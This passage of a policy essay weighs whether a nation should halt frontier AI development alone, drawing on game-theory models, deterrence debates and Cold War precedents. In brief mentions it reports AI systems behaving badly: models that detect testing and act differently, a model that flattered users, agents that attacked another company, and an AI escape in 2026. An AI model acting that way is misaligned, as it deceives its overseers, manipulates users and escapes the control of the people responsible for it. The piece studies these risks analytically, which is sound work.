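| **A stops** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
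| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Each state now does best by copying the other, so stopping together and racing together are both equilibria. This makes the game a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, stopping alone is the worst outcome for the state that does it, with a payoff of 0 in the table. The stag hunt therefore supports mutual restraint but not unilateral withdrawal. With these payoffs, A should stop only if it thinks the chance that B will stop too is greater than one-third.

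Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. To illustrate how large that effect would have to be under their payoffs, suppose China has a 10 per cent chance of stopping if the United States races. Racing is then worth 1.2 to the United States, and stopping is worth 5 times the chance that China follows. Stopping first is better if that chance is above 24 per cent. It could therefore make sense even against a rival that will probably keep racing, provided it makes the rival sufficiently more likely to stop.

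### Whose AI would cause the disaster?

In most models, no level of danger from AI makes stopping a nation's best choice regardless of what its rival does.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and if either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of finishing first, where *x* is below one half. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c*, but if *c* is larger, both countries can stably keep to the normal pace.

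Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25 per cent. The gain is 2, so cooperation is possible if the harm from the danger, *c*, is greater than 2. But if the rival has already accelerated, a country suffers *c* whatever it does, and it loses a further 2 by holding back, even if *c* is 1,000. In every version of their game, Abraham and colleagues find that a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to.

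*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same result for a choice between building superintelligence and not building it. It replies to Hunter Ash, who had written that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1, loss of control −9, and nobody building 0. A state that builds alone then expects a net loss if its chance of losing control is above 10 per cent, which makes the game a stag hunt. If loss of control is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. But if the rival builds anyway, the chance of losing control is the same whether or not the state stops, and stopping only ensures that it won't win, so stopping alone is as good as racing only if loss of control is certain.

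*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an even bleaker case, in which the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect whether a player waits or deploys. A larger catastrophe only widens what the paper calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy early even though they expect to lose by doing so.

All three results assume that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. In the comments on the LessWrong post, its author accepts that the answer changes if the loser's AI could also cause doom. Suppose each side's AI has an independent 20 per cent chance of escaping control, and either escape is fatal to both. If both build, the chance of disaster is 36 per cent and each state's expected payoff is −3.24. If one stops, the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. The state that stopped will probably be dominated, but its expected payoff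 rises to −2.6. With these payoff values, stopping alone is better whenever each AI's risk is above about 11 per cent.

Gan's numerical example of an agreement has a similar turning point. The chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one country advances and 40 per cent if both do. A country that catches its rival cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so it races. If the risk from a two-sided race were above about 53 per cent and nothing else changed, it would prefer to wait. This would be a problem for an agreement, because a country that prefers to wait can't credibly threaten to restart. When Gan used the much higher risks of the main simulation, the threat became credible only after about six months of safety research had made a race easier to survive.

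A state must also decide how bad it would be to lose to a rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction would build it. It would stop if it thought China had less than a 10 per cent chance of succeeding.

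A nation might also stop if it considered extinction much worse than domination. Suppose China would run the same 10 per cent risk of losing control. Stopping would then leave a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe and an 18 per cent chance of domination. That is better than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if domination is less than about 44 per cent as bad as catastrophe. However, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that the same preference can make breaking an agreement more tempting when the risk of doom is low, because a state that fears defeat less also has less to fear from a race.

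### A model with a leader and a laggard

These examples treat the two states as equals or nearly so. Roussel and colleagues add a gap between them, and they find conditions in which a leader should pause even though its rival races. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap (Δ) is the leader's advantage in compute, research and other resources. It is 0 when the states are level.
- The winner's advantage (*W*) runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
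- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (*C*) measures how bad a catastrophe would be for either state, compared with a safe win worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) measures how far luck, rather than capability, decides who wins.

Each state either pauses, which means taking full precautions, or races with a safety level of 0.85. The winner's AI is safe if that state paused, but if it raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that the AI escapes control and ruins both states. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C*.

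The calculation then goes as follows.

1. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). When σ is 0.1, a lead of 0.2 gives it an 88 per cent chance.
2. A state that races against a pausing rival gains 0.15 in speed, exactly the safety it gave up. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the effective lead falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and the leader's chance of winning falls to 62 per cent.
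3. Let *B* be 0.15/σ, the speed gain from racing relative to luck, and let *L* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Comparing the expected payoffs gives two thresholds for each state.
4. If the rival pauses, a state should pause when *C* is at least (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1.
5. If the rival races, a state should pause when *C* is at least (0.85*W*/0.15) × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1.

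In a winner-takes-all race where σ is 0.1, the thresholds simplify to 5.18*L* − 1 for pausing when the rival pauses and 19.73*L* − 1 for pausing when it races. The second is always higher, so catastrophe must be worse to justify pausing alone than pausing together. When the states are level, *L* is one half for both. Each should then pause with a pausing rival if *C* is above 1.59, but should pause alone only if *C* is above 8.86, which means catastrophe would have to be almost nine times as bad as victory is good.

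### The four worlds

Combining the thresholds for both states gives four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, pausing together and racing together are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table shows which values of *C* lead to each world in the same winner-takes-all race.

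| Leader's advantage | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | never | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

Take a lead of 0.2 and a catastrophe twice as bad as winning is good, so that *C* is 2. The expected payoffs are:

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
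|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | Leader 0.88, laggard 0.12 | Leader 0.51, laggard 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | Leader 0.53, laggard −0.26 | Leader 0.45, laggard −0.20 |

The leader should pause whether the laggard pauses or races. If the laggard races, pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 per cent, but makes all of its wins safe. The chance of catastrophe falls from 15 to less than 6 per cent, because a careless laggard has to win before it can do harm. The leader's expected utility rises from 0.45 to 0.51.

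The laggard should race whether or not the leader pauses. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The extra risk of catastrophe is worth taking for a state that would otherwise almost certainly lose. The laggard would pause as well only if *C* were above 3.56.

Pausing alone is in the leader's interest here, but the leader does worse than it would if both paused (0.88). An agreement wouldn't be easy to reach, because the laggard does better by racing while the leader pauses (0.21) than by pausing too (0.12). The leader would have to offer the laggard something, such as a share of the benefits.

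Near-parity favours racing because a state with no lead is likely to lose if it slows down. If two level states are racing and one pauses, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 per cent. Racing together is a stable outcome for any *C* up to 8.86 when the states are level, but only up to 4.31 at a lead of 0.1 and 1.35 at a lead of 0.2. However, a small lead can make a pause harder to agree on than no lead at all. If *C* is 2, two level states could agree to pause, but at a lead of 0.1 the laggard would race regardless and the leader would have to follow. The formulas imply that this problem is worst at a lead of about 0.13.

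Pausing alone is in a state's interest in more cases when winning matters less or luck matters more. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold at which one of two evenly matched states should pause alone falls from 8.86 to 5.9. If σ doubles to 0.2, the threshold falls to about 2.2, because slowing down reduces a state's chance of winning by less when luck has more influence on the outcome.

### A pause that can still win

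In this model, pausing alone can be in a state's interest because a state that pauses can still win the race. Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as a temporary halt to maximise safety, but in the formulas it works like careful development at a lower speed, which is closer to pacing than to withdrawal.

A nation that withdrew completely would give up its chance of a safe win, and if its rival went on racing, the risk of catastrophe would stay at 15 per cent. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 would lose about 0.75 by withdrawing, whatever the value of *C*, because the danger cancels out, as it does in the RAND model.

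Withdrawal could benefit the leader in one case, where it leads the rival to slow down. A rival with nobody left to beat has no reason to hurry, and in this model it would take full precautions. The leader would get 0 from a safe defeat and about 0.75 minus 0.15 × *C* from racing, so withdrawing would be better if *C* were above 5. A real rival might not slow down. A Chinese company would still be competing with other Chinese companies, and its government might doubt that the American halt was genuine.

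### How much depends on the assumptions

The 15 per cent is a judgement, not a survey result. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are around 5 per cent, but that 38 to 51 per cent of more than 2,700 AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes of that severity. The estimate from an earlier survey was a 31 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. These figures measure expectations of how AI will turn out overall, not how much of the risk a state could avoid by pausing, and the model assumes it could avoid all of it. If a pausing leader's AI still had a 5 per cent chance of failing, the leader in the example would get only 0.42 by pausing and would race instead.

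In the model, the same number also sets both the danger of racing and the speed that a state gains by accepting that danger. A higher risk therefore makes a lone pause harder to justify, because it also means a faster rival. At a risk of 15 per cent, one of two evenly matched states would pause alone only if *C* were above 8.86, but at 30 per cent *C* would have to be above about 21. If the risk doubled and the speed gain stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 3. The speed a developer gains by skipping precautions therefore matters as much as how dangerous AI is, but it gets far less attention.

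Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make a pause rational in fewer situations, since a careful leader would have to stay ahead of several hurried rivals. They also assume that the race ends when one state succeeds. If the loser could still build an unsafe superintelligence afterwards, winning would protect a careful leader much less.

In the model, both states have the same *C*, but governments act on their own beliefs about the danger. Suppose the United States and China are level, and one puts *C* at 10 while the other puts it at 1. The more worried state will pause and the other will race. Pausing raises the worried state's payoff only from −1.08 to −1.04 and lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent. The other state wins 82 per cent of the time. The worried state would do better to persuade its rival of the danger, if it could, than to pause.

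Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about AI. They cite the expert statements of 2023, polls in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that AI risk is now taken seriously, but much weaker evidence that any government worries more about losing control of AI than about losing to a rival. Donald Trump's refusal in September 2026 to slow down is evidence against it.

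Leaders also don't always want what is best for their country. Roussel and colleagues mention that a government facing election every four years may prefer short-term gains. A reader of the LessWrong post raised the more personal motive that getting superintelligence soon could let an ageing leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying. The author replied that government leaders probably don't think this way yet, though the heads of AI companies might.

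Such motives could easily change the decision. A state with a lead of 0.2 should pause if a catastrophe would be four times as bad for the country as winning would be good. But if its president personally valued winning three times as much as the country did, the president's own *C* would be 1.33, just under the threshold of 1.35 for pausing against a racing rival, so the president would race. Medical benefits might be a weak reason to hurry, since a treatment invented abroad would probably become available at home too. Power is harder to share, and Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence strong enough to defeat other countries would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own, so a race could be worth winning for a few people even if their country would have been better off without it.

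## Does racing make a nation safer?

A nation with good reasons not to stop alone must still decide how fast to go. It could stay near the frontier while requiring thorough tests, strong security and time for safety research, or it could race as fast as it can and drop any precaution that slows it down. Most arguments against stopping alone support the first policy at least as well as the second.

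In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, defence analysts Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that an all-out race to AGI poses serious risks to American national security, but they don't want to slow AI down. They would rather make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, however fast the technology advances.

### The assumptions behind a race

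In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman make the fullest case that racing defeats its own purpose. They grant the two assumptions behind the argument for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, AI would have to improve so abruptly that other states couldn't keep up, and also defeat nuclear deterrents. The second is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

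If both assumptions hold, a nation must get past three dangers to win. A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was complete. Such an abrupt leap would also leave little time to work out how to control the AI, and a system able to defeat every army could also defeat its makers. If the makers did keep control, they could dominate their own country as well as its rivals. If, for illustration, the nation had an 80 per cent chance of getting past each danger in turn, its chance of getting past all three would be only about 51 per cent.

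This argument applies only to people who expect a decisive victory. Dario Amodei seemed to expect one in 2024, when he hoped that "robust military superiority" could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the dominance the West had at the end of the Cold War. Someone who only wants better drones and more productive factories than China doesn't need either assumption. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

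They also argue that there is no reason to race a rival that hasn't noticed the importance of superintelligence. But a government might race to finish before its rival notices. That would be hard now that the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal has warned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

### Less time to make AI safe

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working together, each doing research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect people to lose control of such a process if anyone runs it at full speed, because current safeguards are unreliable and nobody can practise the later stages without risking that loss of control.

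A race also makes officials willing to accept more risk. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton thought that any chance above three in a million was too high. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a government worried about falling behind would tolerate a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of its AI, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

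Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, writes in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues that companies have already cut corners under commercial pressure. In 2023 they sometimes held a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically got a few days to a few weeks. Better procedures could explain some of the change, but Brundage argues that if they explained all of it, companies would have fixed more of the faults they knew about or could easily have found. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users too much. Short tests look even less adequate because frontier models, as Rendall and colleagues note, can often detect testing and sometimes behave differently as a result.

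Companies can still be cautious while competing. OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in 2026. But OpenAI's longest delays came after its agents had attacked another company, and a government project might not get such a public warning. Slower development isn't automatically safer either, because a company can spend the extra months on customers instead of on safety research.

### Progress that a rival can steal

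A nation that races pays for research that its rival may get cheaply. Even the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Katzke and Futerman argue that if China can steal American advances, it keeps up, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that American companies could keep out a determined superpower. Closing every route for spies could take years. At most of these companies, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and expelling them would send their talent abroad. Gathering everyone else at one isolated site would make the project easier to attack. Security also takes time. In November, Anthropic postponed its next training run partly to protect the model from theft, which a company racing as fast as it could would not have done.

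Theft does more harm to a nation that has stopped developing AI, because it builds no newer models to make the stolen one out of date. That favours racing over stopping, but it is a weaker argument against careful development, because a few months spent on security could protect a lead that took much longer to build. The US government could also try to deter thieves, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear strategy for this a significant gap. It recommends committing in advance to specific responses, such as economic sanctions.

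### Sabotage and preventive attack

A state that expects to lose could try to end the race by force. Between nuclear powers, the victim's ability to hit back usually discourages this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* expresses this as a formula. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, and *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. Attacking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (1 − *π*) × *D* / *π*, ignoring the cost of the strike itself. If *D* is 100, the prize must exceed 100 when the strike has a 50 per cent chance of success, and 900 when it has a 10 per cent chance. But if superintelligence let its owner dominate everyone, nobody could retaliate afterwards, so any deterrent would have to work before the race ended.

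Hendrycks and colleagues propose a deterrent of this kind. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, each great power threatens to disable any project that might let a rival dominate it or lose control of its AI. One of the authors is Alexandr Wang, who had placed the "AI War" newspaper advertisement earlier in 2025. The authors describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and learn about its projects.
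2. Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt the training data or the model itself, or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disrupt data centres or their power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres or power stations.
5. The attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI, or the conflict becomes a wider war.

The paper argues that the great powers are already in this position. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. An open bid for superintelligence would therefore invite sabotage. To prevent misunderstandings, the paper recommends that governments spell out the ladder in advance, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary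 AI services.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, considers the threat neither credible nor stabilising. Without nuclear weapons, he argues, neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant sites on the other's territory. Governments would have no obvious threshold for attacking, so each would watch the other's progress "with an intensity verging on paranoia". He also thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, since nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see more promise in deterrence because it would slow both sides down. But they worry that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left.

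Mazarr's objections apply mostly to the top of the ladder. Covert sabotage doesn't require destroying hundreds of sites, and the results of training runs are hard to predict, so a developer might not realise that a rival had ruined one. Covert sabotage is therefore probably a bigger danger to a racing nation than missiles. It is also a poor deterrent, because an attack that nobody notices can't discourage the next project.

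War looks much less likely than sabotage. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless activity. They are less confident about what would happen if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way, or if the race worsened a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict, but the players faced none of the risks of a real war. China might not want to attack. Karl Mueller suggests in the RAND collection that it could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal the results and try to put them to better use.

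In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash studied what might tempt a state to attack. Another version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes from three scenarios that war is unlikely. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. If so, the loser of the race may have more to fear than the leader, which is a reason not to fall far behind.

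A leading nation could still make an attack less likely by convincing its rivals that it wouldn't abuse its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores this approach. American strategists who call for "escalation dominance" make those rivals harder to convince.

### Power at home

Winning could also endanger the political system a democracy was racing to defend. Anthropic worries that China's rulers, if they had powerful AI, would no longer depend on people to carry out their orders, and Katzke and Futerman have the same worry about the United States. Soldiers can refuse illegal orders, but a superintelligence would reliably do so only if its designers had made it put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Otherwise, a coup would be much easier for whichever company, project leader or security agency controlled the AI. A race adds to the danger because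 the work happens quickly and in secret, which gives voters and legislators little chance to decide whom the AI should obey.

Supporters of a race can reply that American courts and elections might restrain an American winner but not a foreign one. The danger probably also depends on how the country races. As long as several American companies are only months apart, none can easily dominate the rest. A single national project would remove that protection. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended such a project, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

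### Rules given up for speed

Governments that want to win may also abandon rules that protect their own citizens. Abiri (2025), a law professor in China, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. In 2025, for example, the US Congress rejected a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters said the United States needed to beat China. Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation seriously slows innovation, and racing without safeguards makes the country safer overall.

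He disputes the first premise by pointing out that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. That figure dates from early 2025, and such percentages are a poor guide to the lead in months, which seemed to be growing again in late 2026.

His evidence against the second premise is also limited. He cites a pilot programme in which 67 per cent of participants found a government framework for managing AI risks streamlined their work. He also cites a study that linked regulatory sandboxes, which let financial technology firms test products under supervision, to a 15 per cent increase in funding. Neither case resembles a rule that delays a frontier model. Stricter security did slow OpenAI's research.

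Abiri is more convincing on the third premise, because some protections barely slow AI developers down. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, which makes it harder to build a biological weapon whichever country has the best models. A nation gains no lead by giving up such checks. Jackson (2026) similarly treats risk management as a core part of a competitive national strategy in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. Long waiting periods before release are a harder case because they do slow developers down, so a government has to weigh the delay against the danger they reduce.

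### What speed could buy

Racing might still make a nation safer if the nation later used its lead to slow down and work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it if necessary, for example to do extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion. Months of caution may do more good later in the race than earlier, because researchers can then study the dangerous systems themselves and get help from better AI. In 2023, Amodei rejected a pause for a similar reason.

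Suppose a leader is nine months ahead, and a month of safety work will be worth three times as much near the end as it is now. If the leader spends six months of its lead on safety work now and three at the end, it gets the equivalent of 15 months of today's work. If it saves all nine for the end, it gets 27. Saving is better unless the lead shrinks to five months or less in the meantime.

A nation's lead could easily shrink. Rivals can steal or copy the leader's work, and they may speed up in response to a race. Once rivals' models can do AI research, even an unchanged lead gives the leader less time. In Li Gan's main simulation, slowing down mostly near the end was worse than not slowing down at all.

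Rendall and colleagues also have political doubts about Aschenbrenner's plan. It assumes that China would let the United States win, and that Washington could then intimidate China into accepting American safety rules or overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. The plan also needs an American government that wants to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

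Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, favors speed for a different reason. In her chapter of the RAND collection, she argues that the most dangerous period comes before AGI, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are to it. Similar uncertainty led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. A shorter wait would leave fewer chances for miscalculation. AGI could then help governments simulate the effects of a blockade or sanctions, and rivals with comparable simulations might predict each other's reactions better.

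Kreps, however, wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than race for dominance. She assumes that they can observe each other's progress moderately well, for example through published test results and the amount of computing power that developers use. A race gives each side reasons to hide its progress. She acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage.

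She also expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, and cutting a decade from that wait could prevent many crises. But if the wait is only a few years, hurrying removes much less uncertainty and leaves less time to set up the shared standards she wants.

The most persuasive reason to race is that a less careful state might otherwise finish first, but racing reduces the risk of catastrophe only if the racer stays careful enough. Suppose a careful country's AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe at normal speed, its rival's has a 30 per cent chance, and only the first to finish matters. If each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is 20 per cent. Suppose the careful country then races and raises its chance of finishing first to 80 per cent. The overall risk falls to 18 per cent if racing increases the risk from its own AI to 15 per cent, but rises to 22 per cent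 if racing increases it to 20 per cent.

Nobody knows which numbers are more accurate. Americans can't assume they are the careful ones, since the best-known AI escape of 2026 happened at an American company.

### Where the two camps disagree

Much of the dispute is about whether AI will advance in one leap or in many steps. A leap would make winning more valuable but war and loss of control more likely. Mazarr expects steps, with superintelligence emerging at different times in different fields, so that no single moment lets one side dominate. He therefore wants the United States to keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, but sees no need to sprint. Racing makes most sense between these extremes, where a lead is large enough to matter but grows too quietly to provoke an attack and slowly enough for safety research to keep up.

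The evidence is mixed. METR, an evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which gives some support to people who expect a leap. Outside software, Mazarr's view looks stronger, because new weapons and products still need factories and tests.

The camps also disagree about how long a lead lasts. American models generally stayed months ahead in 2026 despite copying on a huge scale, which counts against Abiri's claim that advantages evaporate. But a lead of that size would allow only a short period of caution.

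A leader also may not use its lead to improve safety. Anthropic's training delay shows that a company sometimes will. But Trump refused to slow down even though he thought the United States was at least a year ahead of China, which on Aschenbrenner's theory left plenty of room to be careful.

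## What happened when states gave up weapons or tests alone?

No leading nation has stopped frontier AI work alone, so nobody has seen how a rival would respond. The nearest evidence comes mostly from the Cold War, when governments gave up a weapon or a type of test several times before they had a treaty. Some rivals followed and some cheated, and in the best-known case the president decided not to risk acting alone.

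### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The US Atomic Energy Commission then asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the "Super", a hydrogen bomb. The commission expected the weapon to obliterate 100 square miles or more, according to its memorandum in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

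The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) shows that none of the eight advisers at the meeting supported the effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, although they thought it had a better than even chance of producing a bomb within five years. They disagreed only about the terms on which the United States should hold back. Six of them, including the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the Super, and hoped to set an example. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the president to call the weapon wrong and invite other nations to pledge not to build it.

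Neither group wanted to disarm. The same report urged the commission to intensify work on tactical atomic weapons and to study ways to produce more fissile material. Both groups counted on the existing atomic stockpile to respond to a Soviet Super. Fermi and Rabi added that the United States could probably detect another country's test without inspectors.

President Harry Truman rejected the advice in January 1950. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014) quotes his statement that, as commander in chief, he was responsible for the country's ability to defend itself. Garwin (2021), a physicist who helped design the first hydrogen bomb, writes that the American programme grew out of fear that the Soviet Union would build one first.

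Andrei Sakharov, who designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later supported Truman's side of the argument. He wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as either "a clever feint" or stupidity, and would have taken advantage of it either way. He also dismissed Fermi and Rabi's idea of an agreement, according to *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990). Sakharov is a credible witness because he became a dissident and had no reason to defend Stalin's choices. But he was a young physicist in a closed weapons centre, not one of Stalin's advisers. In the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he describes his position at the time as "practically a mirror image" of that of Edward Teller, the American bomb's leading advocate.

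Even if Sakharov was right about Stalin, the United States might have lost very little by waiting. York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, reconstructed what would probably have happened. Herbert York had directed an American weapons laboratory, and he considered two possibilities:

- In the worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would have tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as it actually did. A cruder Soviet test in August 1953 would already have alarmed Washington into a crash programme, which would have succeeded between September 1955 and April 1956. Countries usually need several years to turn a prototype into an arsenal, so a few months' difference wouldn't have mattered.
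- In the most probable case, the Soviet bomb would have come in 1957 or 1958, after the American one. The American test of November 1952 had told Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues about how it worked.

The second case is an early example of fast following. Garwin agrees that the 1952 test ensured that the Soviet Union would test a similar weapon. *Sakharov's H-bomb* explains that the device the Soviet Union tested in 1953 was really a large boosted fission bomb, and that the gap between comparable American and Soviet designs was three years. People who defended Truman's decision often counted the 1953 device as a hydrogen bomb, which made the gap only ten months.

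York's reconstruction is an informed guess, made with hindsight that Truman didn't have. But it is compatible with Sakharov's account. Stalin might well have gone ahead with the hydrogen bomb, and the large American stock of atomic bombs might still have kept the country safe.

### A test halt without a treaty

In March 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country would stop testing nuclear weapons. He had little to lose at the time, because the Soviet Union had finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one. President Dwight Eisenhower agreed to join five months later, and negotiations began, as *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (2019) recounts. After more tests that autumn, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tested nothing for almost three years. They had no treaty or inspectors, but other countries could detect a test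 in the atmosphere because its fallout can drift for thousands of kilometres.

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. TIME's *Foreign Relations A Degree of Thaw* ranks this with the building of the Berlin Wall as the most tense moment of John F. Kennedy's first year as president. On 30 October the Soviet Union set off a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. Sakharov had objected to the tests. Susan Eisenhower and Roald Sagdeev write in *Sakharov in His Own Words* that Khrushchev replied, at a banquet for party leaders and weapons scientists, that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

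American monitors detected the Soviet explosions immediately, but the government had missed the preparations. The United States restarted underground tests within weeks but didn't test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. The Soviet Union therefore gained nearly eight months of atmospheric test results that the United States couldn't match. This didn't change the balance of power, since the United States still had far more intercontinental missiles, but it annoyed Kennedy. In March 1962 he said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

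### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon unconditionally renounced biological warfare and limited American research on it to defence. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive show that his administration had spent months reviewing the options. The United States kept its nuclear weapons. It also kept its chemical weapons, renouncing only their first use. American officials generally thought germ weapons were too slow and unpredictable to be of much use in battle.

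The renunciation looked like a diplomatic success. The Arab News' *Hypocrisy about biological weapons* calls it the first time a major power had announced it was giving up a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. In 1972 the United States and more than 100 other nations signed a treaty banning biological weapons.

The Soviet Union signed as well, and cheated for about two decades. It had worked with natural germs since 1926. Between 1969 and 1971, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *Biological Weapons in Soviet Union*, it secretly decided to set up a much larger effort to create new military strains by genetic engineering. The CIA also secretly kept a small stock of agents, including anthrax, despite Nixon's order.

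The treaty did not provide for inspections, which would have been hard to design. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) explains that peaceful research on diseases is virtually indistinguishable from military research, since doctors also need to know how infectious a germ is and how it spreads through the air. Western governments became suspicious after anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned the size of the Soviet weapons programme only when its scientists began to defect ten years later.

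Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons probably didn't cause the Soviet programme, which the Soviet government was already considering at about the same time, but it didn't prevent it either. The decision did little harm to the United States because it could threaten nuclear retaliation, and the Soviet Union never used the strains it developed in war. However, anthrax accidentally released from a Soviet military laboratory killed people in Sverdlovsk. An accident in a rival's AI laboratory could also harm a nation that had stopped developing AI.

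### Osgood's theory of first steps

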